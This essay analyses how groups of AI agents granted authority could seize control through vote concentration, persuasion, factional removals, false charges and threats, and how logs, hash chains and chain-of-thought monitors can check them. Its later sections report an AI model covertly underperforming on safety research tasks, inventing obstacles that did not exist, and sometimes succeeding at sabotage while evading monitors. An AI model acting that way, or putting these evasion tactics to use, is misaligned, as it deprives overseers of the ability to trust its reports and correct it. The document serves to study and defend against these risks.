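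Some voters also follow the crowd when they can see who is ahead. Li and Pournaras propose encrypting everyone's choices until voting closes, then revealing them all so that anyone can check the count. In their simulations, this kept voting power more dispersed. But the method suits an election with a closing date better than a standing grant of authority, because if delegations to an agent stayed secret for months, other agents could not warn anyone that it was nearing a majority.

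### Buying and borrowing votes

Concentrated votes are cheaper to buy. In the example with 100 humans, an attacker would need 51 separate deals to buy a majority from individuals, but would get 55 votes at once by gaining control of B. Li and Pournaras report that people can already openly buy delegated voting power on particular proposals at Arbitrum, a blockchain network.

Sealed ballots would make it harder for a vote buyer to check how someone voted. A voter could show the buyer a ballot that followed instructions, then replace it before the deadline. The buyer would see that the voter had submitted again but couldn't tell whether the vote had changed. This protection fails if the buyer demands that the voter submit only once, because the public ledger shows how many times each person has submitted. Sealed ballots would also do little about an agent that offered useful services free to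 anyone who delegated to it. Many people might see that as a reasonable exchange, and the agent could check after each vote whether they had delegated to it as agreed.

In April 2022, an attacker used borrowed money to win a vote at Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project whose members received voting weight for depositing tokens. According to Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability*, an emergency procedure let members with two-thirds of that weight carry out any proposal at least 24 hours old. The attacker deposited tokens, submitted a proposal to transfer the project's assets, and waited out the 24 hours. The attacker then took out a flash loan, which is received and repaid within a single transaction, and deposited the money to get enough votes to carry out the proposal. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* puts the loss at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at $76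 million.

The enforcement worked as designed, which made the problem worse. The program counted the votes, found two-thirds in favour and released the money. Two days later, the project was offering the thief a bounty for returning 90% of the money (Morris, 2022, *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto*).

According to Veridise, the system treated money borrowed for one transaction like a stake held for months. It could have counted only tokens that members had deposited before the proposal appeared. A delay between the vote and the transfer would also have helped, because the attacker had to repay the loan immediately and the remaining members could then have cancelled the decision. The system did have a 24-hour wait, but it came before the vote, when the attacker did not yet have a majority.

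Even when votes come from people and can't be borrowed through a flash loan, an agent could collect thousands of delegations in an afternoon by offering a discount, use them on one decision and let them go. Counting only delegations older than the proposal would block this too. Withdrawals should still take effect immediately, since a waiting period would protect an agent that had just betrayed its supporters.

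### Persuaded voters and tired approvers

An agent could also win votes by argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. They were still more persuasive when the experts chose the issues, did research in advance, practised for hours and competed for £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as canvassers from a fundraising firm did.

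This advantage seems to come from how much information the AI systems can produce quickly. After coaching, human experts matched an AI system restricted to human speed and message length. A voting system could impose similar limits on agents that ask for authority. It could also have other agents reply to each request and wait a day before putting a new delegation into effect. The limits would have to cover an agent's helpers as well, or the agent could send 20 of them to the same voter.

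No one in these experiments was asked to give the AI system power. People may be more suspicious of a system that argues for its own authority, and the contest took place only in text. The results are still a serious problem for the LessWrong scheme, which can't easily ban persuasion because it relies on agents justifying their requests to humans. If a proposal has 45 supporters among 100 humans, an agent has to convince only six more, and it can do so without faking a vote or breaking a rule.

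An AI system can sometimes get a request approved without persuading anyone, because nobody reads it. Chen and colleagues, citing the AI company Anthropic, note that people approve most of the permission requests they receive from coding agents. This does not prove carelessness, since most requests may well be harmless, but a high approval rate does give people a reason to stop reading. If an engineer reads one request in ten carefully and approves the rest unread, a bad request has a 90% chance of going through unread. Adding a second approver with the same habits lowers that chance only to 81%, and it could be higher if each relies on the other to read carefully.

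An agent could exploit this by splitting a suspicious request into several dull ones, as the purchasing agent's requests happened to be split. The engineer would be more likely to read at least one of them, with a 41% chance for five requests, but that one might look harmless. An up-to-date list of everything the agent can now do would be more useful than another prompt about the next small step.

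Sending the engineer fewer requests would also help. With a limit of 50 machines, the purchasing agent can handle ordinary nights without asking, and it contacts the engineer only when it needs more than 50 machines or a login that lasts longer than a week.

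## What stops agents from abusing the power to remove other agents?

A login that expires every week limits an agent's authority, but the agent can still misuse that authority for days before the login expires. Other agents may notice the misuse before any human does, which is the main reason for letting them suspend one another or vote one another out.

Removing an agent changes who is left to vote, read the logs and object. A group of agents could therefore take over a system through a series of removals that each followed the rules. This would still be a power grab, because nobody would have granted the group that control.

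### Purges, false charges and threats

Suppose the delivery company lets its agents vote on removals. The purchasing agent and its allies could vote out rivals, such as an agent that wants the same budget for repairing vans. They could also vote out the agent that checks invoices, which has few votes and little money but is the most likely to discover the account at the second provider. Removing one auditor may help them more than removing three rivals, because they can then break other rules unobserved.

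Agents could also bring a false charge. If the purchasing agent leaves machines idle and blames the scheduling agent's poor plans, the company will see real waste and a plausible culprit. Agents could also threaten removal without carrying it out. An agent told "support our budget or we will call a vote on you" may comply. This abuse is the hardest to detect from a list of removals, because no removal takes place. The evidence would be in the messages, or in an agent's sudden change of mind about the budget.

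Agents may also fail to remove a peer that deserves it. The scheduling agent needs the purchasing agent's machines, so voting out the purchasing agent would delay the scheduling agent's own work. The scheduling agent might also expect a counter-accusation, or wait for another agent to go first. Models may be lenient towards other models, which would affect audits as much as votes.

Rules that make purges harder also make it more likely that a bloc will shield a guilty member. Suppose removal takes a share *q* of the votes of all *n* members, including the accused. A bloc can remove anyone once it has *qn* members, but it can block a removal once it has more than (1 − *q*)*n*. With ten agents and *q* at 70%, seven can carry out a purge and four can shield a guilty member. Raising *q* to 90% raises the number needed for a purge to nine, but any two agents can then protect each other.

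### Five agents out of ten

Who is counted can matter more than the percentage required. Suppose that ten agents share a system in which 70% of those present may remove an agent, and that five of them form a faction. At full attendance, the faction has only half the votes. If only seven attend, including the whole faction, its five votes are 71% of the total, which is enough to remove an agent.

| Vote | Members | Members outside the faction | Outsiders who must be absent for the faction to win |
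|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Second | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Third | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Fourth | 7 | 2 | 0 |

Each removal makes the next one easier. After three, seven agents remain, five of them in the faction, and the faction can expel the last two outsiders with everybody present. It may not have to wait for absences to make the earlier removals. It could call votes during the overnight run, when the other agents are busy, and a purchasing agent in the faction that rents the machines its opponents run on could switch off some of those machines.

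Requiring votes from 70% of all ten members, whether or not they attend, stops the faction at the first vote, because it needs seven votes and has five. The company should keep counting from ten even after some agents are gone. If it counted only current members, three justified removals of outsiders would lower the requirement to five votes, and the faction could then remove the remaining outsiders on its own. The drawback of a fixed count is that if four agents crash at the same time, the other six can't remove anyone, however guilty, until the company replaces the missing agents.

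A minimum attendance of eight would also stop the faction, because five votes out of eight are only 62.5%. But any three agents could then protect an ally from removal by staying away.

A human veto leaves the faction with a majority but requires a person to approve each removal. The sequence ends at the first removal the person refuses. If that person resembles the engineer who reads one request in ten and approves the rest unread, there is a 73% chance that all three removals are approved unread. The veto would be much stronger if each request came with a record of earlier votes, which would show the same five agents voting together against one outsider after another.

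The company could also limit removals to one per quarter. The third removal would then come six months after the first instead of the same evening. If the company uses that time to fill each vacancy with an agent from outside the faction before the next vote, the faction never has more than five of the ten agents. Otherwise, the limit only postpones the takeover. And if three agents really are plotting together, the company can remove only one immediately and has to keep the third for another six months. Any such limit should therefore exempt suspensions.

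### Athens and Hyperbolus

Humans have long experience of removal by vote. In the fifth century BC, Athenians could exile one citizen for ten years through a vote called an ostracism. They decided once a year whether to hold one, and if they agreed, it took place about two months later. Each voter wrote a name on a piece of broken pottery. According to Plutarch's *Life of Aristides*, the vote was void if fewer than 6,000 people took part, and otherwise the man with the most votes had to leave but kept the income from his property.

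Several of the rules of Athenian ostracism would suit AI agents. Athens had a quorum, a delay and a limit of one removal a year, and the exile could come home with his property intact. The Athenians recalled some exiles early when Persia invaded. But there was no charge, evidence or defence, so the result didn't have to depend on what a man had done. Exiling someone also didn't take a majority. If 6,000 votes had split almost evenly among four men, about 1,500 could have exiled one of them.

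Plutarch, a biographer writing about five centuries later, tells of an illiterate voter who didn't recognise Aristides and asked him to write "Aristides" on his piece of pottery. The man's only complaint was that he was tired of hearing Aristides called "The Just". The story may be invented. Archaeologists found firmer evidence of organised voting in a well near the Acropolis, which held 190 pieces bearing the name of Themistocles, apparently in the handwriting of only fourteen people. A group may have prepared them to hand out, although a trader could also have made them to sell to voters who couldn't write.

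At the last ostracism, in about 417 BC, everyone expected the Athenians to exile either Nicias or Alcibiades, who led rival factions. According to Plutarch's *Life of Nicias*, a politician named Hyperbolus stirred up the people against both men, hoping to become a match for whichever stayed. The two rivals met secretly, combined their factions and had Hyperbolus exiled instead. Plutarch admits that Theophrastus, a much earlier writer, named Phaeax rather than Nicias as Alcibiades' rival, but in both versions Hyperbolus was exiled. The Athenians felt that the leaders had made a mockery of ostracism and never used it again.

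The case suggests a weakness in schemes that rely on rivalry to keep agents in check. Nicias and Alcibiades each had good reason to want the other gone, but each also faced a serious risk of exile, and a deal removed that risk for both. Two agents that expect a vote against one of them could make a similar deal to remove a third, perhaps the one that asked for the vote. A rule that voters may judge only the agent named in the charge, and only on the evidence for that charge, would have prevented the Athenian deal.

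### Impeachment and the constructive vote

In the United States, removing a president requires a charge and is much harder. A majority of the House of Representatives can impeach a president, which means bringing formal charges, but removal takes two-thirds of the Senate. In 1868, senators voted 35 to 19 in favor of convicting Andrew Johnson, one vote short of two-thirds. No president has lost office through a Senate trial, though Richard Nixon resigned in 1974 under the threat of one.

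Impeachment is also often proposed but rarely succeeds in other countries. Ginsburg, Huq and Landau (2021), in *The Comparative Constitutional Law of Presidential Impeachment*, counted at least 210 proposals to impeach a head of state between 1990 and 2018, and ten removals. They think the two-thirds rule in the United States has the side effect of letting members of Congress accuse a president for political credit, because they know the attempt will almost certainly fail. A high threshold may protect innocent agents from removal but expose them to more accusations.

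An accused agent facing a removal vote can sometimes remove the voters first. In 1991, Sri Lanka's president, Ranasinghe Premadasa, faced an impeachment motion that some members of his own party supported. He expelled the dissidents from the party, and under the constitution they then lost their seats. Similarly, a purchasing agent could cancel the machines of any agent that votes against it. Freezing the accused's power over the voters as soon as a charge is made could prevent this.

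Ginsburg and colleagues also find that courts can make an impeachment's findings more credible. In 2004, South Korea's parliament impeached President Roh Moo-hyun, which suspended his powers. Two months later, the Constitutional Court ruled that his violations were not serious enough for removal, and he returned to office. Parliament could suspend the president quickly, but the final decision belonged to a court with no claim to the presidency.

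Germany's rules address a different danger, that a majority will remove a chancellor without agreeing on a replacement. According to the Bundestag's *Motions*, a guide to parliamentary procedure, a motion of no confidence must name a new chancellor. A quarter of the members must sign it, 48 hours must pass before the vote, and the successor needs a majority of all members, not only of those present. The first attempt, in 1972, got 247 of the 249 votes it needed, so Willy Brandt stayed in office. The second, in 1982, replaced Helmut Schmidt with Helmut Kohl with 256 votes in favor.

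Naming a successor would help the delivery company too, because someone has to rent machines the night after the purchasing agent is removed. The accusers would also have to reveal whom they want in its place. If they propose an agent from their own faction, the human with the veto has a reason to look more closely. But the requirement works poorly in emergencies, when the safest choice may be to leave the post empty for a while.

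The German ballot is secret, which protects members from retaliation but makes bribery harder to trace. Deutschlandmuseum's *Chancellor Brandt remains in office* describes the rumours of bribery that quickly followed the surprise result in 1972. Historians now generally believe that East Germany's secret police paid for at least one of the missing votes. Secrecy might also protect an agent voting on a dangerous colleague. A workable compromise is to hide the ballots from other agents but let a human auditor open them later.

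### What happens when people can expel one another

Political cases are few and each has many causes, but an experiment can hold the rules constant. In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (2005), Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman put students at Brown University into groups of 16 for 15 rounds. In each round, every student received ten experimental dollars and chose how much to keep and how much to put into a common fund. Each dollar in the fund paid 20 cents to every member, so a contributor lost 80 cents on each dollar while the group as a whole received $3.20.

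Without expulsion, the students contributed 67% of their money in the first round and 8% in the last. In the other version, half of the current members could vote someone out after any round but the last. Expelled students went to a second group and received half as much money in each round. Each student who voted for a successful expulsion paid 25 experimental cents, but failed votes cost nothing.

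Among students who had already played without expulsion, contributions started at 83% once expulsion was allowed and rose to 98% by the twelfth round. The groups used the power sparingly, expelling fewer than three members each on average. Everyone expelled was either the lowest contributor or the second lowest, expelled together with the lowest. Students who received some votes but stayed in the group usually contributed more afterwards, so the votes worked as warnings. Average earnings were higher in every group with expulsion than in any group without it, even when the expelled members were included.

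This is good evidence that a removal vote can improve behaviour without leading to a purge. Two features of the game probably helped. Everyone saw exactly what everyone else had contributed, so a false charge would have been pointless, and nobody could profit by expelling a generous member. When everyone contributed fully, expelling one member would have cost each of the others $2 a round. An agent that expels its auditor doesn't face that kind of loss and may gain a great deal.

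The voters were not especially public-spirited. Students who contributed less tended to cast more votes against low contributors, and a few voted to expel high contributors. Expulsion required votes from half the group, which seems to have kept the votes against high contributors from mattering. Contributions fell sharply in the last round, when no vote could follow. Cinyabuguma and colleagues take this as a sign that fear of expulsion had left little room for trust to develop. Agents that behave well only because others can remove them might change just as quickly if they found a way to avoid removal.

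That is also a reason not to make removal votes too rare. *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment* reports a follow-up experiment in which members could expel others only after the fifth of 15 rounds. In one version, they could also vote to punish remaining members after the tenth round, and the threat of punishment raised contributions in the rounds before that vote. A limit of one removal per quarter could leave agents with little to fear for the rest of the quarter, unless other sanctions remain available.

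People do punish cooperators under other rules. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) describes a similar game played by 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds, and each member received 20 tokens per round. After seeing what the others had contributed, any member could pay one token to take three from another. No vote was needed, and nobody learned who had punished them.

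In some cities, students punished mainly those who had contributed less than they had, but in others they were about as harsh on people who had contributed as much or more. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment and think much of it is revenge, because students generally did more of it after being punished themselves. In Boston, the average contribution was 9.3 tokens without punishment and 18 with it, while in Athens it was 6.4 without and 5.7 with. Punishment did not significantly raise contributions in five of the 16 cities, and the cities with the most antisocial punishment had the lowest contributions.

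No generous member lost a place in the expulsion experiment, which required a vote. Voting may have protected the generous members, or the participants may have had little wish to expel them. All the participants were students at Brown, about an hour's drive from Boston, and the Boston students were the least inclined of all to punish cooperators.

Herrmann and colleagues also found more antisocial punishment in societies with a weak rule of law, and they see their results as a reason to centralise punishment in the state. For AI agents, this suggests leaving the final decision to a human authority, although a correlation across 16 groups of students is modest support. Agents may not feel anything like revenge, but they learn from human writing, and an agent that works out who voted against it last time could also retaliate.

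### Elimination games for language models

Researchers have begun to put language models into games in which players remove one another. Each game captures a different part of the problem.

In the "Exclusion" game of *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), every agent must vote to remove another agent in each round. An agent is removed only if it receives a set share of the votes. Agents can message a few chosen contacts, who receive the messages in the next round, and the agents win if they reduce the group to a certain size in time. The game is close to a controlled test of the faction problem, since success depends on coordinating against a target through a limited number of messages.

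In *Agent Island* (2026), seven AI players with anonymous names talk privately, make their pitches and eliminate one player in each of five rounds. The eliminated players then choose the winner from the last two, so a player that betrays everyone may reach the final and lose there. This vote resembles a human appeal in one respect, since those who remove others must later answer for it.

*The Traitors* (2025) comes closest to the question of guilt. In each round, secret traitors eliminate a faithful agent, then the survivors discuss whom they suspect and remove the agent with the most votes. All the agents can see the public discussion and the voting patterns, so traitors gain by making this evidence misleading. If a game starts with ten agents, two of them traitors, and the group votes out a faithful agent in each of the first three rounds, only two traitors and two faithful agents remain.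 Each wrongful removal brings the traitors closer to controlling the vote, just as every removal does for the faction of five.

Games like these can show how well models build coalitions, spot liars and lie themselves. They are weaker evidence about whether models would start a purge. In Exclusion, agents win by removing others, and in the other two games someone must be removed even if no one has done wrong. A fairer test of restraint would let agents vote to remove nobody, give them ordinary work to do, and make a purge advantageous but unnecessary.

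### Suspend first, argue later

Most safeguards on removal take time, and a dangerous agent can use that time. An agent that can create logins could create hundreds in the 48 hours that Germany requires before a vote. The best answer is to separate stopping an agent from punishing it. Suspension should be quick and easy to reverse, and deletion should be slow.

Suspending an agent can require much less evidence of guilt than deleting it. As a rough example, suppose that suspending an innocent purchasing agent for a night costs $2,000 in late deliveries, while leaving a guilty one running costs $200,000. Suspension makes sense once the chance of guilt exceeds 2,000/(2,000 + 200,000), or about 1%. If deleting an innocent agent costs $50,000 to put right, and deleting a guilty one that is already suspended prevents only another $10,000 of harm, deletion makes sense only when the chance of guilt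 is above 83%. Deletion may also destroy evidence that other investigations need.

If two agents can suspend a third for four hours, a faction can abuse that power by suspending its opponents just before a vote. The company should keep counting suspended agents as members and postpone any vote on other matters in which they would have taken part. It also has to decide what happens if no human responds within the four hours. If the suspension lapses, a dangerous agent goes back to work, but if it continues, a faction could silence an auditor for a whole weekend by acting on a Friday night.

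The better default depends on what the suspended agent can do. An agent that spends money or creates logins should stay suspended until a human responds. An auditor that can only read logs and send reports should resume work automatically, since it can do little damage in the meantime.

Ruan and Zhang include a similar emergency brake in AgentCity. Software can freeze suspicious work without waiting for a human, so the check still operates if the adjudicators are slow. A freeze is also faster than a vote, and no faction can block it by voting. But an agent that learns the threshold for a freeze could stay just below it, or try to make a rival's conduct look suspicious enough to cross it.

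Once the accused has stopped, the logs of both sides can be compared. The accuser's log is as important as the accused's, because it may show that the purchasing agent left the machines idle before it complained about them. In an emergency, waiting for this comparison before acting could be disastrous, while comparing the logs the next morning only prolongs the interruption if the accused is innocent. The comparison may also expose private information, such as customers' addresses or confidential prices.

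A right of reply would have helped Aristides, and it can expose mistakes that a log alone doesn't reveal. For example, the purchasing agent might explain that an engineer approved the second account by telephone. But a guilty agent may be more persuasive than its accuser. The company can reduce this risk by limiting the length of the reply, requiring evidence for each claim, and keeping the agent suspended while it replies.

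The judges should gain nothing from the outcome, so the accused's budget, votes and tasks should not pass to them or to the accusers. This rule conflicts with Brin's idea of rewarding systems that report others, because rewarding convictions also encourages false charges. A fixed reward for useful evidence, whichever side it favours, would do less harm.

Choosing judges by lot helps only if the faction is small compared with the whole group. In the system of ten, suppose a member of the faction accuses an outsider, and three judges are drawn from the remaining eight agents. Four of those eight belong to the faction, so it has a 50% chance of a majority on the panel. If the system had 100 agents and the faction still had five, the chance would be about 0.4%. A small company would have to borrow judges from elsewhere, who would need longer to understand the work.

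Appeals to humans don't have to slow an emergency response if agents can suspend another agent immediately but must wait for the appeal before deleting it. Appeals take people's time, though, and offer little protection if people approve almost every removal. The company could test for this by checking how often appeals succeed. If agents remove dozens of others in a year and humans never reverse a decision, either the agents are unusually careful or the appeals aren't being read.

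Penalties for false charges are the hardest safeguard to set, because a penalty that deters lies can also deter agents from reporting honest suspicions. Suppose an agent gains *R* if its charge proves correct and loses *P* if it doesn't. An agent that weighs only these two amounts will make the charge when its confidence exceeds *P*/(*P* + *R*). If the penalty is nine times the reward, the agent stays silent unless it is more than 90% sure. If the company wants to hear about suspicions held with 20% confidence, it has to keep the penalty below a quarter of the reward. Athenian courts used a softer rule in most public prosecutions and fined an accuser only if he won less than a fifth of the jury's votes.

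It would be better to punish agents heavily for fabricating evidence and not at all for honest mistakes. An agent that saw another agent open an unexplained account could then report it within seconds, even at 20% confidence, without risking punishment if the explanation turned out to be innocent. Telling fabrication from honest mistakes depends on logs that neither the accuser nor the accused could have altered.

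## What would the logs record, and can they be trusted?

If the scheduling agent accuses the purchasing agent of renting machines that no route plan needs, a judge could check five layers of a log: actions and their results, messages between agents, grants and uses of authority, chains of thought, and measurements of activity inside the models. The layers differ in how early they could reveal a power grab and in how easily an agent could keep evidence of it out of them.

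### What each layer shows and hides

Actions are the easiest layer to confirm, because outsiders often have their own records of them. The cloud provider knows how many machines it rented out, whatever the agent logs. This layer could show that the purchasing agent opened its account at the second provider and what it ran there. It wouldn't show why, since an agent looking for cheap night prices and one building a reserve outside the company's control would make the same first few rentals. An observer might have to wait until night prices rose to see whether the agent kept the account anyway.

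Messages could show an agent recruiting allies for a removal vote, or threatening another agent that depends on its machines. They could also show which agents knew about the second account and kept quiet. But agents might use a channel that nobody records, such as comments in a shared file, or agree on secret meanings for ordinary phrases.

The record of authority lists who granted each permission and when the agent used it. A program can easily search it for uses with no matching grant, such as the second account if the log covers that provider. This search would miss a build-up of approved permissions, which a running total would help reveal. If the agent could start 50 machines in the first month and 400 in the fourth, somebody should ask why, even if a person approved every increase.

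In AgentCity, the blockchain design with three branches, a public ledger records every connection between the software services that do a job. Any owner can use it to work out which service does which task and on what terms, but 200 services that each connect to six others would produce 1,200 connections, too many for a person to trace by hand. The ledger doesn't record what happens inside each service. Ruan and Zhang accept that agents' reasoning is opaque and rely on rules that everyone can read.

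The chain of thought is the layer most likely to reveal a purpose before the agent acts on it. If the purchasing agent writes that an outside account would survive a budget freeze, an observer could learn its purpose in the first week, while its actions might not reveal it until the fourth month. An observer could also use the chain of thought to clear an agent that wrote only about prices. Both uses depend on the agent writing down the relevant reasoning.

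Measurements of a model's internal activity might help detect deception when its written reasoning looks innocent. A language model computes with long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to recognise patterns in them that tend to accompany deception. But a probe detects only what researchers trained it to detect, and its alarm would not reveal what the agent was planning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring.

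### A chain of three entries

None of these layers is good evidence if the accused can rewrite it. Engineers make rewriting detectable with a hash chain. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the text changes the fingerprint. Each log entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it.

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are impractical to calculate by hand. A toy function can show the principle. It adds the number of machines rented to the previous fingerprint, multiplies the sum by 37 and keeps the last three digits.

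| Entry | Machines rented | Previous fingerprint | Calculation | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 20 | 000 | (0 + 20) × 37 = 740 | 740 |
| Tuesday | 50 | 740 | (740 + 50) × 37 = 29,230 | 230 |
| Wednesday | 30 | 230 | (230 + 30) × 37 = 9,620 | 620 |

Suppose Tuesday's route plan needed only 20 machines, and the purchasing agent later changes the 50 to 20. Tuesday's fingerprint becomes 120, because (740 + 20) × 37 is 28,120. Wednesday's entry still contains 230, so anyone who repeats the calculation can see that somebody changed the log.

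The agent could rewrite Wednesday's entry as well. With 120 as the previous fingerprint, (120 + 30) × 37 is 5,550, and the chain is consistent again. But it now ends in 550 instead of 620, so anybody who noted the 620 on Wednesday night can prove the change. They could also tell if the agent had deleted Wednesday's entry instead, because the remaining two entries would form a valid chain but end in 230.

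So the company has to keep sending the latest fingerprint to someone the agent can't influence, perhaps another firm. That firm doesn't need to see the log. If the company sends a fingerprint every hour, the agent has at most an hour to rewrite an entry undetected.

The toy function is too weak for real use, since a record of renting 1,050 machines on Tuesday would have the same fingerprint as a record of renting 50. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

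### True, complete and on time

If the agent wrote "20 machines" on Tuesday evening while renting 50, the chain would keep the false entry unchanged. It would also remain intact if the agent never mentioned the second provider.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade evidence from 0 to 3 by who could have altered or invented it. An agent's own account of what it did gets 0. Logs get 1 if the agent can't alter them but its provider can. Records get 2 if nobody can change them undetected once they are committed, as in a hash chain with an outside witness. Records get 3 if they are made inside sealed hardware that can prove what program it ran, which also guards against invented records.

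Even the top grade does not show that a record is complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that applied their grades to its own records of 3,413 public web addresses. It had to exclude 82 addresses because its software might have read only part of the content, and in 74 of those cases the software stopped at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A fingerprint of such a partial reading is correct but covers only the beginning of the page. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every important record include whether the observation finished, what it was meant to cover, and what it left out and why. At the delivery company, "no unapproved rentals" would become "no unapproved rentals at the first provider; others not checked".

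The record of Tuesday's rental should therefore come from the cloud provider's server, which counts machines to bill for them. The agent's own account is still worth keeping for comparison. The agent should be able to add entries to the log but not change or delete them, and it should not control the machine that stores the log or be able to turn logging off. A purchasing agent can get around all of this by renting a machine from a second provider, where nobody has installed logging. Payment records are a useful check on that, because the second provider will charge for the machine.

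An agent that learns of an accusation before handing over its log can alter the log to fit the accusation. According to Ruan and Zhang, AgentCity requires agents to commit their records before any evaluation begins, so that they can't fabricate them afterwards. The delivery company could have fingerprints of both agents' logs filed with the outside firm before either agent knows of a dispute. When it suspends an agent, it should preserve the accuser's and the accused's logs at the same time.

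An agent that expects scrutiny could still lie from the start. But it would have to keep its story consistent with invoices, server records and other agents' logs for months, without knowing which of them a judge would check it against.

### Can written reasoning be relied on?

Recording an agent's chain of thought in a hash chain proves only that the agent wrote those words at that time. Researchers call the text faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. The text meets a more modest standard, monitorability, if a reader can use it to work out something important, such as whether the agent is about to cause harm. Even incomplete reasoning can meet this standard.

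*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, gives two reasons to expect models' written reasoning to be informative. Models tend to think out loud even when they don't have to, and sometimes they have to because of how they work. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which pass each fragment of text through a fixed stack of layers. Information travels up the stack but can return to the bottom only when the model writes something and reads it back. A long enough series of reasoning steps must therefore pass through the text, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers.

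Misbehaving models had often stated their intentions openly in their reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack". Korbak and colleagues still called the opportunity to monitor reasoning fragile. A model could write harmless reasoning while the harmful part took place in its activations, and some dangerous actions need little reasoning. By that logic, the purchasing agent could open a second account without writing much, but concealing a network of accounts for four months would take planning that is harder to do without writing it down.

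*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) splits monitorability into legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning that matters). A hash chain does not improve either one. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, tests a monitor directly by multiplying the share of misbehaviour it catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

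The news was still reassuring in March 2026, when OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. To test how well models could control their reasoning, researchers had told them to follow restrictions such as avoiding a certain word. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking followed the restrictions 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. GPT-5.2, told not to write "XOR", wrote it, noticed the mistake, and then wrote it four more times.

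Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra said that the new model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra followed such restrictions 60.9% of the time in reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. The 0.3% for GPT-5.4 isn't directly comparable, because longer reasoning is harder to control.

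Most of the drop in monitorability occurred because Astra wrote shorter reasoning than Sol and more often wrote almost none. In several tests, the gap largely closed when both wrote equally long passages, but in others it remained. In one set of health questions, a cue the testers had added shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave grounds that appeared unrelated to the cue.

OpenAI also instructed Astra to carry out sabotage in a simulated environment without being caught, and it sometimes succeeded. Monitors that saw its actions did much better than those that saw only its reasoning. In ordinary tests, monitors that saw only actions did substantially worse than those that saw its reasoning. Together, these results are a good reason to log both actions and reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide elaborate reasoning inside innocent text, so the risk may lie mainly in tasks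 that need little written reasoning. It also found Astra more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions overall.

The cause is in dispute. Fortune (2026) described reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design in which some reasoning steps are not in natural language. Such a design would weaken the argument that long reasoning must pass through the text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who signed the 2025 position paper, criticised the reporting for causing undue alarm and said OpenAI had limited its use of the method.

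In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) later found that models that predict text better also reason better without writing, and that some changes of architecture also improve this unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase models' control over their written reasoning. The March study had found that one kind of reinforcement learning reduced this control, as The Decoder reported, so the effect may depend on how developers train models. Pachocki and colleagues call their measures imperfect but expect monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent. Control over written reasoning doesn't prove deceit, however, and Inc. Russia reports that in some tests models with more control were no better at evading monitors.

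A gap in the written reasoning has already mattered in real work. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes a report from OpenAI researchers who noticed Astra abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist when it worked on safety research. On matched coding tasks, Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the researchers described the work as safety research, and about 16% when they described it as improving capabilities. Most of the original sessions contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors did not flag them as misalignment. One of the researchers said they had no evidence that the behaviour was strategic, and that Astra might have found the tasks dubious without wanting to refuse openly. A judge reading those logs would have struggled to tell whether Astra was sabotaging the work or was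 just reluctant to do it.

The layer is still worth having. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, wrote that the investigation would have been much harder without transcripts of the agents' reasoning, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026).

A judge should treat incriminating reasoning and clean reasoning differently, because as monitorability falls, clean reasoning stops being useful evidence of innocence before incriminating reasoning stops being useful evidence of guilt. Suppose an accused agent has a 10% chance of being guilty, and that 60% of guilty agents and 1% of innocent ones write something incriminating. An incriminating passage then raises the chance of guilt to 87%, and a clean log lowers it to about 4%. If monitorability falls and only 20% of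 guilty agents write anything incriminating, such a passage still raises the chance to 69%, but a clean log lowers it only to about 8%.

### Why not train the model to think good thoughts?

A participant in the LessWrong thread asked why, if people can read an AI system's thoughts, they don't just train it to do good things while thinking good thoughts. The commenter who had suggested the logs replied that nobody can reliably tell good thoughts from bad in all situations. Such training can also remove the evidence of bad behaviour from the system's thoughts without stopping the behaviour.

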